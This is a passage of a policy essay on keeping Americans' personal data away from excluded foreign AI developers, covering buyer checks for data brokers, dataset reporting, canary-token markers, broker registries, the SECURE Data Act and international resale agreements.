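Hausenloy and colleagues propose making it harder for an excluded developer to buy training data unnoticed. Data vendors would have to verify who their customers are, much as banks do, keep records of each deal, and tell the government who had asked for certain datasets. Regulators would set the purchase size at which the checks begin.

These checks were designed for vendors, but brokers need them at least as much. In the Duke test, a mandatory check would have revealed the university behind the purchases.

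A front company with genuine registration papers would still pass the check, but it would have to leave a name, an address and a record of what it bought, which investigators could compare across sellers. Banks' checks on money launderers similarly make deception harder without ending it. Checks also wouldn't stop sales that the law permits, such as those from American vendors to Chinese labs. A ban would stop those sales, but the vendors would lose the roughly $500 million a year that the labs reportedly spend.

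The paper's second proposal would require vendors and large AI developers to report the sources, size and composition of their datasets to a government auditor. Companies would have to disclose trade secrets, and the government would need experts who could interpret the reports. To address these problems, the paper proposes strict security and a threshold that exempts small developers. But models of behavior trained on personal data take so little computing to train that a rule written for the largest models would not cover them.

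The third proposal is to plant markers, known as canary tokens, in sensitive datasets. For text, a marker is a random string that appears nowhere else. It could work like this:

1. The data's producer adds the string to its documents and registers it with a regulator.
2. The regulator privately gives the string to AI developers, who must search their training data for it and leave out any document that contains it.
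3. If a developer trains on the documents anyway, the model may memorize the string. A tester types the first half and sees whether the model completes it. If the missing half is 12 random digits, a model that had never seen it would guess correctly once in a trillion attempts.
4. The model may remember the string too faintly to repeat it. The tester can then check whether the model considers the real string more probable than an invented one of the same form. A model that has seen neither is equally likely to favor either one. If it favors the real string for all 20 markers in a dataset, the odds of a coincidence are 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

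A vendor could also put unique markers in each customer's copy of the data. If a marker turned up in a Chinese company's model, it would show which customer had passed the data on, which a contract alone cannot do.

Markers are easy to defeat, however. A developer that wants to hide its sources can delete odd-looking strings or have another model rewrite the documents. Ordinary data cleaning may also remove markers by accident. A model often fails to memorize something it sees only once, but repeating a marker makes it easier for the developer to find. Testers also need access to the model, and the comparison in step 4 needs the model's probabilities, which a company may not reveal. Nobody outside an intelligence agency could test a model that the agency kept to itself. The list of markers is also a risk, since a developer that received it could use it to find the dangerous documents.

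Location and payment files have no natural place for a random string, but a broker could add invented people instead. Companies that rent out mailing lists have long added decoy addresses to catch customers who reuse the lists. If anyone wrote to a decoy address, the broker would learn that its list had spread. Detecting an invented phone inside a trained model would be much harder, because a good model of movement learns common routines and largely ignores one strange journey. Hausenloy and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unknown how often any of these markers would survive training.

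### Make every broker disclose its buyers

Stanford HAI recommends registration laws like California's nationwide. Only four states regulate brokers now. A registry can reveal whether excluded buyers are getting data and whether AI developers are using it, though it does not stop sales. Those are the two things outsiders know least about in this market.

California's yes-or-no questions are too crude to help a regulator tell harmless sales from dangerous ones. To do that, a national form would have to ask for each foreign or AI customer's name and country, what kinds of data it bought, how many people the data described and whether the customer meant to train a model with it. The regulator could also check the broker's answers against the customer's. Brokers already have most of this information in their contracts and invoices, so the extra paperwork should be modest, but they seldom ask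 what a customer will do with the data and would have to start.

Brokers could fairly object that their customer lists are trade secrets. A public list would also show foreign intelligence services which companies hold the most useful records and are willing to sell them. Filing the details confidentially and publishing only totals would meet both concerns, though journalists and researchers would then have to trust the regulator to look for violations. EPIC found the 33 brokers with foreign customers because California had published their answers.

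The federal registry in the SECURE Data Act would reveal less than California's does. Brokers would tell the FTC what categories of data they sell and whether they have a "purchaser credentialing process" (a way of checking buyers), but they would not have to report whether they had sold to foreign adversaries or AI developers. The public version needs to contain only a search tool and links to each broker's privacy policy and consumer rights page. The bill also uses a threshold of 50% of annual gross revenue to define a data broker, according to the law firm Finnegan. That would probably leave out large companies that sell personal data as a sideline.

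The bill goes further than California in one respect, because it would require any company it covers, not only a broker, to state in its privacy notice whether it sends or sells personal data to a "covered nation". That would include a carmaker selling its own drivers' locations. But the notice would not have to give amounts or name buyers, and a company that sold through a reseller in a third country could probably answer no.

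### Agree on resale with other countries

All these measures weaken once the data leaves the United States, and the resale promise in the bulk data rule binds only the first foreign buyer. Other governments could help by forbidding their own companies to resell the data to countries on an agreed list, and by sharing the names of front companies they discover.

The alternative is to make American sellers monitor their customers, which CCIA also opposed. It argued that sellers should only have to get the promise in writing and stop dealing with any buyer they know has broken it. It also asked for 18 months to rewrite contracts, and the department allowed about three. CCIA is right that an American company has little power to audit one in Singapore. But a seller that never checks will never learn of a breach, so CCIA's version would leave the promise almost useless. The best argument for an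 agreement is that a local regulator is better placed to inspect the buyer's records.

In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls on chipmaking tools under pressure from the United States. Those controls had a chance of working because only a handful of companies make the tools. A similar agreement on personal data would be harder to enforce, because the data has thousands of sellers and a reseller can move to a country that has not signed. Some governments would also refuse to treat China, a major trading partner, as an adversary. An agreement among the countries with the largest advertising markets would still help, because most of the fresh location data comes from them.

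Allies would probably want something in return for policing the resale of Americans' data. The US rule protects only Americans, which gives Germany, for example, little reason to help. Congress could extend the rule to residents of countries that offer Americans the same protection, but American brokers would lose more sales.

Washington could also act alone by adding countries to its list. Wyden's 2025 amendment with the Republicans Cynthia Lummis and Tom Cotton would have done this for PADFAA. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which means senators could call it up later but did not vote on it then. A longer list would catch more resellers, but it would cut off honest customers in friendly countries and might make their governments less willing to cooperate.

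During the rulemaking, one commenter warned that the rule would damage health, scientific and commercial exchanges with allies and trading partners. The Department of Justice answered that it had consulted dozens of federal agencies, including the health department and the Office of the US Trade Representative. The consultation gave those agencies a chance to object, but it does not establish that the damage will be small.

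Other governments may also copy the rule and use it against the United States. China restricted data exports years before the rule, and its 2021 Data Security Law lets it retaliate against countries that discriminate against it in the data trade. Europe is the more serious worry for American companies. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down earlier agreements on sending personal data to the United States because of US surveillance. A European government that wanted to restrict sales to American buyers could now cite Washington's own reasoning and US agencies' warrantless purchases of location data.

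Such limits would hurt medical research most. American researchers are among those who pay for access to UK Biobank, and there is no sign that Britain plans to exclude them. But if Britain applied the American threshold of 100 genomes to the United States, that access would become illegal.
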